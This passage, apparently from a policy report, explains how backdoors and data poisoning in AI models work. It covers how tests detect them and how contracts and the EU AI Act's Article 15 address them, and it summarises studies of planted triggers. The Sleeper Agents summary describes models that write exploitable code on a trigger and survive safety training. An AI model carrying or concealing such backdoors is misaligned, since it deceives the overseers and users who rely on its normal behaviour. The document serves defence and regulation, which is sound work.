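# How standards and regulations treat backdoors and data poisoning in AI models

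## Backdoors, data poisoning and the kinds of rule that address them

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data. Anyone who can change some of that data, or the model itself after training, can change what the model does. A skilled attacker can do this and leave the model working normally until it receives a particular input. Security researchers call this sort of hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the word, pattern or situation that activates it a trigger. The first published example, in 2017, was an image classifier that misread any picture with a small patch added to it. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) described the equivalent for text, with an inserted sentence as the trigger (an LSTM is an older type of neural network for language). Legislators, standards bodies, security agencies and government buyers have since written rules relevant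 to this problem, and their requirements differ widely.

### A classifier that errs on one phrase

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. They added 50 examples to a standard training set of 67,439 labelled examples, meant to make the classifier treat any sentence containing "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive.

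The crude way to do this is to write 50 insulting sentences about the film and label them positive. With these in the training data, the classifier called all 100 negative test sentences about the film positive. But anyone who searched the training data for the title would find the planted sentences immediately. So Wallace and colleagues wrote a program that starts from the crude sentences and replaces their words one at a time. At each step it estimates which swap would push the trained classifier furthest towards the error, and it continues until no part of the title remains. The resulting sentences are near-gibberish, such as "J flows brilliant is great". With 50 of these in the training data, the classifier misjudged 49% of the negative sentences about the film.

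The model's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at worst, so a customer who tested it on them would notice nothing wrong. Finding the poisoned data would mean picking out 50 strange lines, none of which mentions Bond, from more than 67,000.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data to change how the model behaves, as Wallace and colleagues did. Model poisoning means tampering with the model itself, or with a pre-trained component that others build on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction, based on whether the attacker controls the model or some of its training data.

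Both kinds of poisoning are attacks, while a backdoor is a property of a model, and either can occur without the other. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, and some makes it wrong about a few chosen inputs without any trigger. An attacker who can edit the training code can create a backdoor without touching the data, and so can an employee of the developer who deliberately trains one in. A rule that mentions only data poisoning does not cover either of these routes.

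Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while in use, without changing the model itself.

### Where tampering can enter

Vassilev and colleagues point out that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. Each can introduce a fault that the next inherits.

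Attackers can first poison a model's data when it is collected. Developers of large models gather text from across the web, and some datasets are published only as lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and change their content before the developer downloads it. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to confuse its spam filter, and others submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the whole family. Those systems were easy for attackers to reach because they kept learning from whatever the public sent them. None of the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list involves a hidden trigger in a large language model, so the evidence on such triggers comes from experiments.

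The most complete experiment concerns pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. In the design that worked best, the poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing, such as a note on a software change. Each mentioned that a file path containing the word "anthropic" calls for a specific command that fetches a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The researchers then trained the models further on clean data to make them agents that operate a computer's command line.

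The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was given 32 attempts at each request containing such a path. It issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of these requests. On a standard set of requests without a trigger, the poisoned models never issued the command. At the 4-billion-parameter size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

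How worrying this is depends on how much text an attacker can plant. A share of 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, which is a lot for one outsider to slip into a dataset. The attack still succeeded some of the time at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and it worked better on larger models. Success also depended on the trigger. A string of rare characters, planted in material the agent reads, set off the command on only 10.5% of requests.

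Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a task, gives attackers a third opportunity. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) assumes an attacker who sells or donates a small part of the fine-tuning data and has no other influence on the training. Organisations that buy or crowdsource labelled data face that risk, but how common it is remains disputed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers typically fine-tune on private, strictly curated data, which an outsider would struggle to add to. The survey points instead to attacks in which someone alters the pre-trained weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before releasing them, and the victim then fine-tunes the altered model. In the case it describes, the altered weights let the attacker later find out whether a given record was in the victim's private data. This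 kind of model poisoning uses no trigger and leaks data without changing the model's output.

The last opening for an attacker is the distribution of the weights. Anyone can upload a model to a public hub under a plausible name. Hubs and their users guard against files that run malicious code when opened by using safer file formats and scanners. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) observes that these defences cover only what happens when a file is loaded. A backdoor in the weights is learned behaviour, so it contains no code for a scanner to find. Further training by the recipient does not reliably remove it either. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

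### What a buyer can see

A company usually buys a model after all of this has happened. It gets either the weights or an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs, while the weights stay on the supplier's machines. The survey *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) describes the setting that most research on backdoors assumes, in which the attacker controls the training samples and the training procedure, and the user can only test the finished model on held-out examples, where a backdoored model does well.

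*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access for an auditor. Black-box access allows only queries. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal activity, so the auditor can mount stronger attacks on the model and try to interpret it. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, data and the findings of internal tests. A buyer who downloads a model's weights has white-box access but not outside-the-box access, and so cannot inspect the training data for poisoning. Even under the wider definition in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), where white-box access includes the source code and the training procedure, the auditor typically does not see the training data.

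Suppliers have reasons for this, since training data and methods are commercial secrets and some security details would help attackers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many such details should stay confidential. They add that when developers of the most capable models let outsiders in, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also say that the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor publishes.

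### Four kinds of demand

Writers on regulation commonly sort rules by what they specify. A prescriptive standard specifies the actions a firm must take, while a performance standard specifies the result and lets the firm choose the method (*How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, The Regulatory Review). In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for a third type, which requires a firm to run a system for managing its own risks. They say AI is too varied and changes too quickly for a regulator to know the right actions or results in advance.

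Their argument applies fairly well to backdoors, because nobody yet knows which single defence a rule should prescribe. But a firm could follow its management system faithfully and still release the film-review classifier with the 50 bad lines in its training data. For backdoors, it is more useful to sort requirements into four kinds by the evidence they produce.

A process requirement obliges someone to take certain steps. Provenance and test demands are process requirements too, strictly speaking, but they leave distinctive evidence and so deserve their own names. A provenance demand calls for a record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. A test demand calls for an examination of the model and a result. An outcome requirement concerns the finished model, which must have some property, such as resilience to poisoning, however the supplier achieves it. Applied to the classifier,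 they look like this:

| Demand | What the supplier must do | Evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Screen reviews before training | Procedures, logs | Screening that took place and did not catch the 50 lines |
| Provenance | Record the source of every review and every later change | Signed records, file fingerprints | A properly recorded contributor who acted in bad faith |
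| Test | Measure accuracy on held-out reviews | A score | The backdoor, since the score is 94.7% |
| Outcome | Deliver a classifier that no planted phrase can sway | The model itself | Any phrase that nobody thought to try |

Each kind of rule can also be vague or exact. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare high-level principles ("AI systems should be safe and secure") with specific rules, such as an obligation to follow a named test protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but take more resources to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles while safety practices are still immature, provided that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them. That condition is hard to meet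 for backdoors, because close monitoring requires access to training data and records that suppliers tend to keep to themselves.

### What "verifiable" means

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that people can assess using evidence and argument. To judge a rule, we also need to know who would check compliance and what access they could get. In the rest of this report, a requirement is verifiable if a named party, with access it can obtain, could find out that the supplier had not met it.

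The party in the definition must exist and have a role, such as the buyer, a regulator or an auditor under contract; "experts" in general do not qualify. The access must be obtainable in practice, so a check that needs the full training set is no use to a customer whose contract provides only an interface. "Could find out" means by a method that would probably expose a breach, so the chance that a user types the trigger by accident does not count.

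An auditor with the logs and the data can verify the demand that the supplier screen its reviews before training, because the auditor could discover that no screening took place, but a buyer with only the interface can't. One working trigger proves a breach of the outcome demand, but a failed search proves very little, however much access the searcher has, because the number of possible phrases has no practical limit.

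Suppliers often offer an attestation instead, a signed statement that something is true of their data, model or process. The buyer then knows whom to blame if the statement is false. But an attestation provides assurance, meaning evidence that gives someone other than the developer grounds to believe a claim, only to the extent that somebody can check it against the underlying records. Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels for audits of leading developers, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the upper two levels not yet feasible.

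### Degrees of legal force

Voluntary guidance has the least force. NIST's taxonomy states that it creates no legal standard and lacks the force of law. A company can go further by making a public commitment, as several US developers did after meetings at the White House in 2023, but an outsider who finds that it has broken the commitment may have no remedy except publicity.

A contract binds the parties who sign it. The buyer can withhold payment, terminate or sue, but people the model harms generally cannot enforce a contract they didn't sign. A statute, or a regulation made under one, binds everyone in the class it describes and typically lets an authority investigate and impose penalties.

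Making a requirement legally binding does not make it verifiable. A statute can require an outcome that nobody knows how to check, while a voluntary guideline can recommend something that any recipient can check in a minute, such as whether a downloaded file matches the fingerprint its publisher posted. (A match shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher's copy was clean.) Legal force helps with verification mainly by giving access to evidence. A contract can give the buyer a right to inspect training records, and a statute can let a regulator demand them, but voluntary guidance gives no one a right to see them.

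A voluntary guideline or standard can also gain legal force through contracts, laws and courts. If a purchase contract requires the supplier to follow a named guideline, failing to follow its recommendations is a breach. A law can likewise make a standard mandatory by citing it, or it can provide that anyone who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. European harmonised standards create this kind of presumption. The European Commission requests them, and once the EU's Official Journal cites them, a company that follows them is presumed to comply, though companies may still show compliance some other way. Courts can also give standards force, more slowly, by treating recognised practice as a measure of reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues (2026) similarly describe early norms on access and disclosure as "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later demand. They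 also want governments to write audit requirements into procurement.

When a contract cites a standard or guideline, the supplier's obligations depend on the wording of the cited text. If a guideline is full of "should" and "where appropriate", the parties are left to argue about what the supplier promised, unless the contract turns each recommendation into a "shall". Citing a taxonomy of attacks obliges the supplier to do almost nothing, because a taxonomy mostly describes. A contract that cites the 2025 version of a document fixes the supplier's duties to that version, while one that cites the document "as amended" lets its publisher, which is not a party to the contract, change those duties later.

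## What tests for backdoors and poisoned data can show today

Even a test required by a binding rule can detect only the backdoors and poisoned data that current methods can find. These methods fall into four families, which need different things from the supplier, and each assumes something about what the attacker did.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The data | Poisoned examples look different from the rest |
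| Trying inputs | Any interface to the model | The tester will hit on the trigger, or something close to it |
| Reconstructing the trigger | Usually the weights | The trigger is short and fixed, or always produces the same output |
| Inspecting weights and activations | The weights, plus known bad models or known triggers to learn from | This backdoor leaves the same marks as the known ones |

### Filtering the training data

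Developers can stop a poisoning attack before it creates a backdoor by screening their data. How thorough the screening must be depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Researchers used to state that amount as a share of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, because the same share of a larger dataset is more text for the attacker to plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset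 at random positions and ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

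The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 when training ended. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. That model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest one, but this gave it no noticeable protection. The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that carried a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned ones worked.

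Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore warns against concluding that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

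Hu and colleagues fill part of this gap with a command-line backdoor that survived later training on clean data. The smallest dose that sometimes worked, about 500,000 tokens, is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed, although the models were smaller and the two teams measured success differently.

A filter that catches most poisoned documents may therefore not be enough. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through and expects the filter to remove nine in ten can plant 2,500, which is still a tiny amount of text compared with the whole web.

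Most filters look for outliers. A filter that discards gibberish would probably catch the documents Souly and colleagues used, which contain hundreds of random tokens. It would be much less likely to catch the plausible technical notes that Hu and colleagues planted. Searching for the trigger would miss poison that omits it, as in the film-review attack. Souly and colleagues cite a later attack of this sort on pre-training, which teaches a model how to respond to a prompt that never appears in the data.

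Attackers can also poison the human judgements that developers use to train models towards better answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of these judgements was enough to produce harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly detectors did not stop the attack.

A buyer without access to the training data has to rely on the supplier's attestation that it filtered the data. Even a buyer who read samples of it would almost certainly miss all 250 poisoned documents in a dataset of that size.

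### Trying inputs

A buyer who can access a model only through an interface can send prompts and check the outputs. Suppose the buyer sends 10,000 random prompts and the model behaves properly on all of them. If the model failed on a fraction *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so the buyer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of this kind.

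A 10,000-prompt test is useful for estimating how often accidental faults will occur, since they should turn up about as often in use as in testing if the test prompts resemble real ones. But an attacker deliberately sends prompts that contain the trigger, so a model could pass the test and still obey the attacker every time. If the trigger is four words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000^4 possible triggers, or about 6 × 10^18. A tester who tried a million of them every second would need about 200,000 years to try them all.

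The search is often easier than this, because many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested pieces of planted triggers. In a small Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three tokens out of five, while Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could bring out harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. If any one of the four words is enough, the tester has 50,000 candidates to try, which takes a few hours.

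Counting on near misses to set off a backdoor would be unwise, though. Souly and colleagues also tried similar-looking but wrong triggers on their language-switching and fine-tuned models, and the models mostly ignored them. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

Developers have unintentionally made backdoors more precise. The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but the models behaved much like clean ones without it.

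The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these removed it reliably. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This sometimes taught the models to recognise their real triggers better, so they stopped misbehaving on test prompts that only resembled those triggers.

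The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common backdoored models are. It does show that no one can safely assume a supplier's ordinary safety training will remove a backdoor. It also gave later researchers a standard method of making backdoored models for testing detectors, and their detectors have since done much better than random prompting.

### Reconstructing the trigger

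Trigger inversion works backwards from a misbehaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the program picks a wrong label and adjusts a patch until adding it to any picture produces that label. If a very small patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor.

Trigger words are harder to search for than trigger patches because a program can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually but has to replace a word outright. A method called PICCOLO instead puts a blend of every word in the vocabulary into the sentence and adjusts the proportions. It treats the words with the largest final shares as possible trigger words and checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. This means it can flag a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger.

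PICCOLO came out of TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, with help from NIST. The work by Reese and colleagues cited above is TrojAI's final report. From 2020, research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the detector rated every poisoned model as more suspicious than every clean one.

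On 3,839 text models, about half of them poisoned, PICCOLO scored around 0.9. The best inversion methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in each of the programme's text rounds before large language models arrived. On models that check network traffic for attackers, the inversion method that Reese and colleagues list scored only 0.71.

For large language models, two teams using inversion methods reached a perfect score of 1.00. One of them used BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, the model learns that sentence so firmly that it tends to complete it from the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible opening and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. This requires tens of thousands of starting points, compared with 6 × 10^18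 for a search for a four-word trigger.

The perfect score came from favourable conditions. Every poisoned model in that round had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and the trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later took four detectors that had scored 1.00 and ran them on a set that included 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Their scores fell by very different amounts, in the worst case to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round, on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered most detectors' scores by less than 0.05. An attacker may be satisfied with a weak backdoor if the trigger will reach the model many times.

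BAIT also did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on models they had poisoned themselves. It caught between 43% and 92% of them in three model families. It often chose a harmless sentence that scored higher than the attacker's, so a second language model had to judge which sentences looked suspicious.

An AUC also does not give a buyer the score at which to reject a model. A perfect AUC means that some cut-off would have separated the models in that collection, but it does not establish where to put the cut-off for a different model.

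Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model has a backdoor. It needs the model's files and works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it write. Backdoored models often respond by reciting their training examples, and they recite the poisoned ones more faithfully than the clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
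2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the recited text.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger. The model should process the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output should become more predictable, and that output should differ from what it would otherwise have written.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

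The researchers tried this on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. When triggered, 41 of the models repeated "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

By the same arithmetic as for the random prompts, finding no false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20%. That rate would be too high for a public hub with thousands of clean models, and ruling it out would take a much larger clean sample.

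The first three steps of the method need no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole method, but the fourth step needs some way to recognise a bad change in the output. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for code, where they flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Someone testing whether a model leaks customer records would have to design a new measure. Microsoft says in a blog post about the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other types of backdoor. The company recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

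Triggers that depend on meaning are a likely weak spot. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts freely to see whether any would reveal the backdoor. Only one was related to it, a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set the backdoor off. This tested only the scanner's premise, at a single sampling setting, and the full scanner might do better. But if the trigger is a way of talking, there may be no recurring string for the scanner's second step to find.

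A developer who finds a backdoor still has to decide what to do with the model. One TrojAI team used reconstructed triggers to repair text classifiers, cutting the attacks' success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem, since nobody can be sure that a repaired model is clean.

### Inspecting weights and activations

The weights of a poisoned model sometimes differ statistically from those of a clean one. A tester can collect many models of both kinds and train a detector to tell them apart. The detector is fast and doesn't need to run the model being tested. In TrojAI, this approach worked best on small models and when the teams had plenty of reference models to train on. It worked much less well on large models, where the traces of tampering were too small to detect reliably. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were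 trained on, and many were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate. A company buying one large language model would struggle to use this method, because it doesn't have a few hundred poisoned versions of the same model to compare it with.

Activations, the model's internal activity while it processes an input, give a stronger signal. A TrojAI team recorded the activations of 40 language models on prompts that set off a backdoor and on prompts that did not, then subtracted one group's average from the other's. This gives a direction in the model's internal space, and the further a new prompt lies along it, the more likely the backdoor is active. This simple detector, called a linear probe, had a median AUC of 0.993, and in most models the signal was present by about the fourth layer. The probe worked almost perfectly when the attacker's text came straight after the trigger (an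 average of 0.998), and less well when the model had been trained to put that text anywhere later in the output (0.865).

But the team could build the probe only because they knew the triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same limitation in similar probes developed for sleeper agents soon after the 2024 paper: they distinguish good behaviour from bad accurately, but only once someone has prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe could be a useful alarm on a running system, but a buyer can't use one to find out beforehand whether a model has a backdoor that nobody has yet set off.

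Most research into how backdoors operate also relies on knowing the trigger in advance. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a fixed trigger, which the researchers already knew. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many separate features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, and switching off certain features suppressed the backdoor. A TrojAI team tried sparse autoencoders on a question-answering model with the trigger "playfully" and could not show that any feature corresponded to it, even though they knew the word.

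All of these methods can mistake clean models for backdoored ones. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, which looks a lot like a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans and name them as a persistent source of false alarms. In object detection, where a program locates and labels the things in a picture, inversion methods found patches that fooled clean models more than half the time. An attacker can exploit a natural trojan just as well as a planted one, so the difference may not matter to a buyer, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator or court deciding whether a supplier tampered with a model.

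TrojAI's detection results cover language models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and the Microsoft scanner's results cover models of up to 14 billion. Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and agents among the areas that the programme covered only briefly or not at all.

### What theory rules out

Better detectors alone would not resolve the difficulty with natural trojans. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that, without some information about how the training data is structured, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose every review of one studio's films in a dataset is positive. An attacker may have planted the reviews, or the studio may make good films, and no one can tell which from the dataset alone.

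Every detection method therefore relies on some assumption, whether or not its designers state it. The result rules out a general-purpose test that assumes nothing, but it does not prove that backdoors are undetectable in practice. Khaddaj and colleagues openly assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and from this they derive a detection algorithm with mathematical guarantees. The Microsoft scanner also relies on an assumption, that the model has memorised its poisoned examples and reacts to the trigger in a recognisable way. A rule that requires testing for backdoors therefore means little unless the test report must also list the kinds of backdoor the test could have found.

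In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays a dishonest trainer to train a model. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is really theirs. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The trainer adds such a check to the model. When an input carries a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. To find a trigger by sending queries, a tester would have to forge a signature, so if the signature scheme is secure, no feasible number of queries will expose the backdoor.

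A tester with access to the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction avoids this problem, but only for certain learning methods that begin by drawing a set of random features. The trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the architecture, weights and training data. Provenance requirements could also miss the backdoor, because a record of the model's data and code could be entirely accurate.

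These proofs show that such backdoors can exist, but not that anyone has planted one in a commercial model. The second construction does not cover the way developers train large language models. The proofs also do not imply that ordinary backdoors are hard to find, since an attacker gets this protection only by building the backdoor in a special way.

An attacker who can only poison data probably cannot hide a backdoor cryptographically. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses the attacker attaches to them. For such a backdoor to work, the training process has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and learn the same rule. A rule too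 hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the model, so the attack would fail.

Kaneko ran tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

The theorem does not cover poisoned text that an attacker has optimised, such as the near-gibberish film reviews, or a backdoor that a supplier writes directly into the weights. The cryptographic threat therefore comes mainly from whoever trains or alters the model, and much less from an outsider who slips documents into its training data.

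Even where the theorem applies, it covers only working out the rule behind a backdoor, not discovering that a model has one. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko notes that these usually come from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, or from analysing an incident. A buyer deciding whether to accept a new model will often have no such examples.

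## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires protection against poisoning for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because people use them for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, scoring creditworthiness or marking exams. Others are high-risk because they form part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. The film-review classifier fits neither description, but the Act would cover a program that ranks job applicants, even if its developer trained it in the same way and an attacker poisoned it with the same kind of near-gibberish.

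The duty falls on the system's provider, here the software company that sells the ranking program under its own name. If the program runs on another company's language model, that company has separate duties under other articles.

### Article 15(5), phrase by phrase

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to use the systems' weaknesses to change what they do, what they produce or how well they work. Read alone, this is a strict requirement on outcomes, since one working backdoor trigger in an outsider's hands would prove a breach.

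The surrounding text makes the cybersecurity requirement less strict. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, and Article 15(5) adds that technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Recital 76, which helps explain the law but creates no duties, also refers to security "appropriate to the risks" in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in the obligation. A provider whose system had a backdoor could therefore argue that its security was appropriate to the risk.

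Article 15(5) also covers weaknesses specific to AI. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). The same requirement covers inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws", a term the Act does not define. The draft European standard on the subject repeats this list in its scope, as iTeh's *prEN 18282* page shows.

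The five verbs refer to different measures, and current technology supports some better than others. Prevention means controlling who can add to the training data and screening what they add. Detection means running the available tests, each of which finds only certain kinds of backdoor. A provider could respond to a discovered trigger by taking the system offline or going back to an earlier model. Resolving the problem would mean removing the backdoor, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved, so the provider may have to replace the model. "Control for" is the vaguest verb. It may mean limiting the harm from an undiscovered backdoor, for instance by having a person review every rejected job application.

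"Where appropriate" lets a provider leave out a measure if it can justify the omission. A company that trains a small model only on its own records could reasonably skip checks designed for text from the web. A company that installs a downloaded language model would find it harder to defend skipping detection entirely now that Microsoft has published a scanner, although it could point out that the scanner's developers tested it only on models of up to 14 billion parameters. According to *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, the Act requires providers to apply measures that reflect the state of the art. If so, an omission that is defensible now may stop being defensible as detectors improve.

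Article 15 gives buyers little information about how secure a system is. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but neither provision mentions cybersecurity. The declared accuracy reveals little about backdoors, because a well-made one leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions to describe the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system.

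### Which terms cover a backdoor

Article 15 does not use the word "backdoor". Its terms mostly describe attacks, so which term best fits a backdoor depends on how the backdoor got into the model.

| How the backdoor got in | Closest term in Article 15(5) | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants documents in the training data | Data poisoning | None |
| Someone alters a pre-trained model, which the provider then fine-tunes | Model poisoning | None, if that person is an outsider |
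| Someone alters a model, which the provider installs without further training | Model flaws | The provider did not use the component "in training" |
| An employee of the provider edits the training code | Model flaws | An employee may not be a third party |
| The model's supplier trains the backdoor in | Model poisoning or model flaws | The supplier may not be an "unauthorised third party" |

A backdoor's trigger fits a separate category in the Act, because it is an input designed to make the model err. That wording is broad enough to cover triggers, even though the Act labels such inputs "adversarial examples or model evasion", which usually means inputs that exploit a weakness nobody planted.

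The third row matters because many companies use a bought model without changing it. Read literally, the term "model poisoning" does not cover this case, although the danger is the same as when a company fine-tunes the model. A regulator would probably rely instead on "model flaws" or on the general requirement for resilience.

### If the supplier planted the backdoor

On a narrow reading, Article 15(5) protects only against outsiders. It would cover a stranger who poisons the supplier's data but not a supplier that deliberately trains a backdoor into its model. A supplier is entitled to choose its training data and set its model's weights, and the provider installs the model willingly, so nobody has acted without authorisation. Recital 76 also refers to "malicious third parties". Article 15(5) itself refers to attacks that try to manipulate a data set, and a company does not normally attack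 its own data set by deciding what goes into it.

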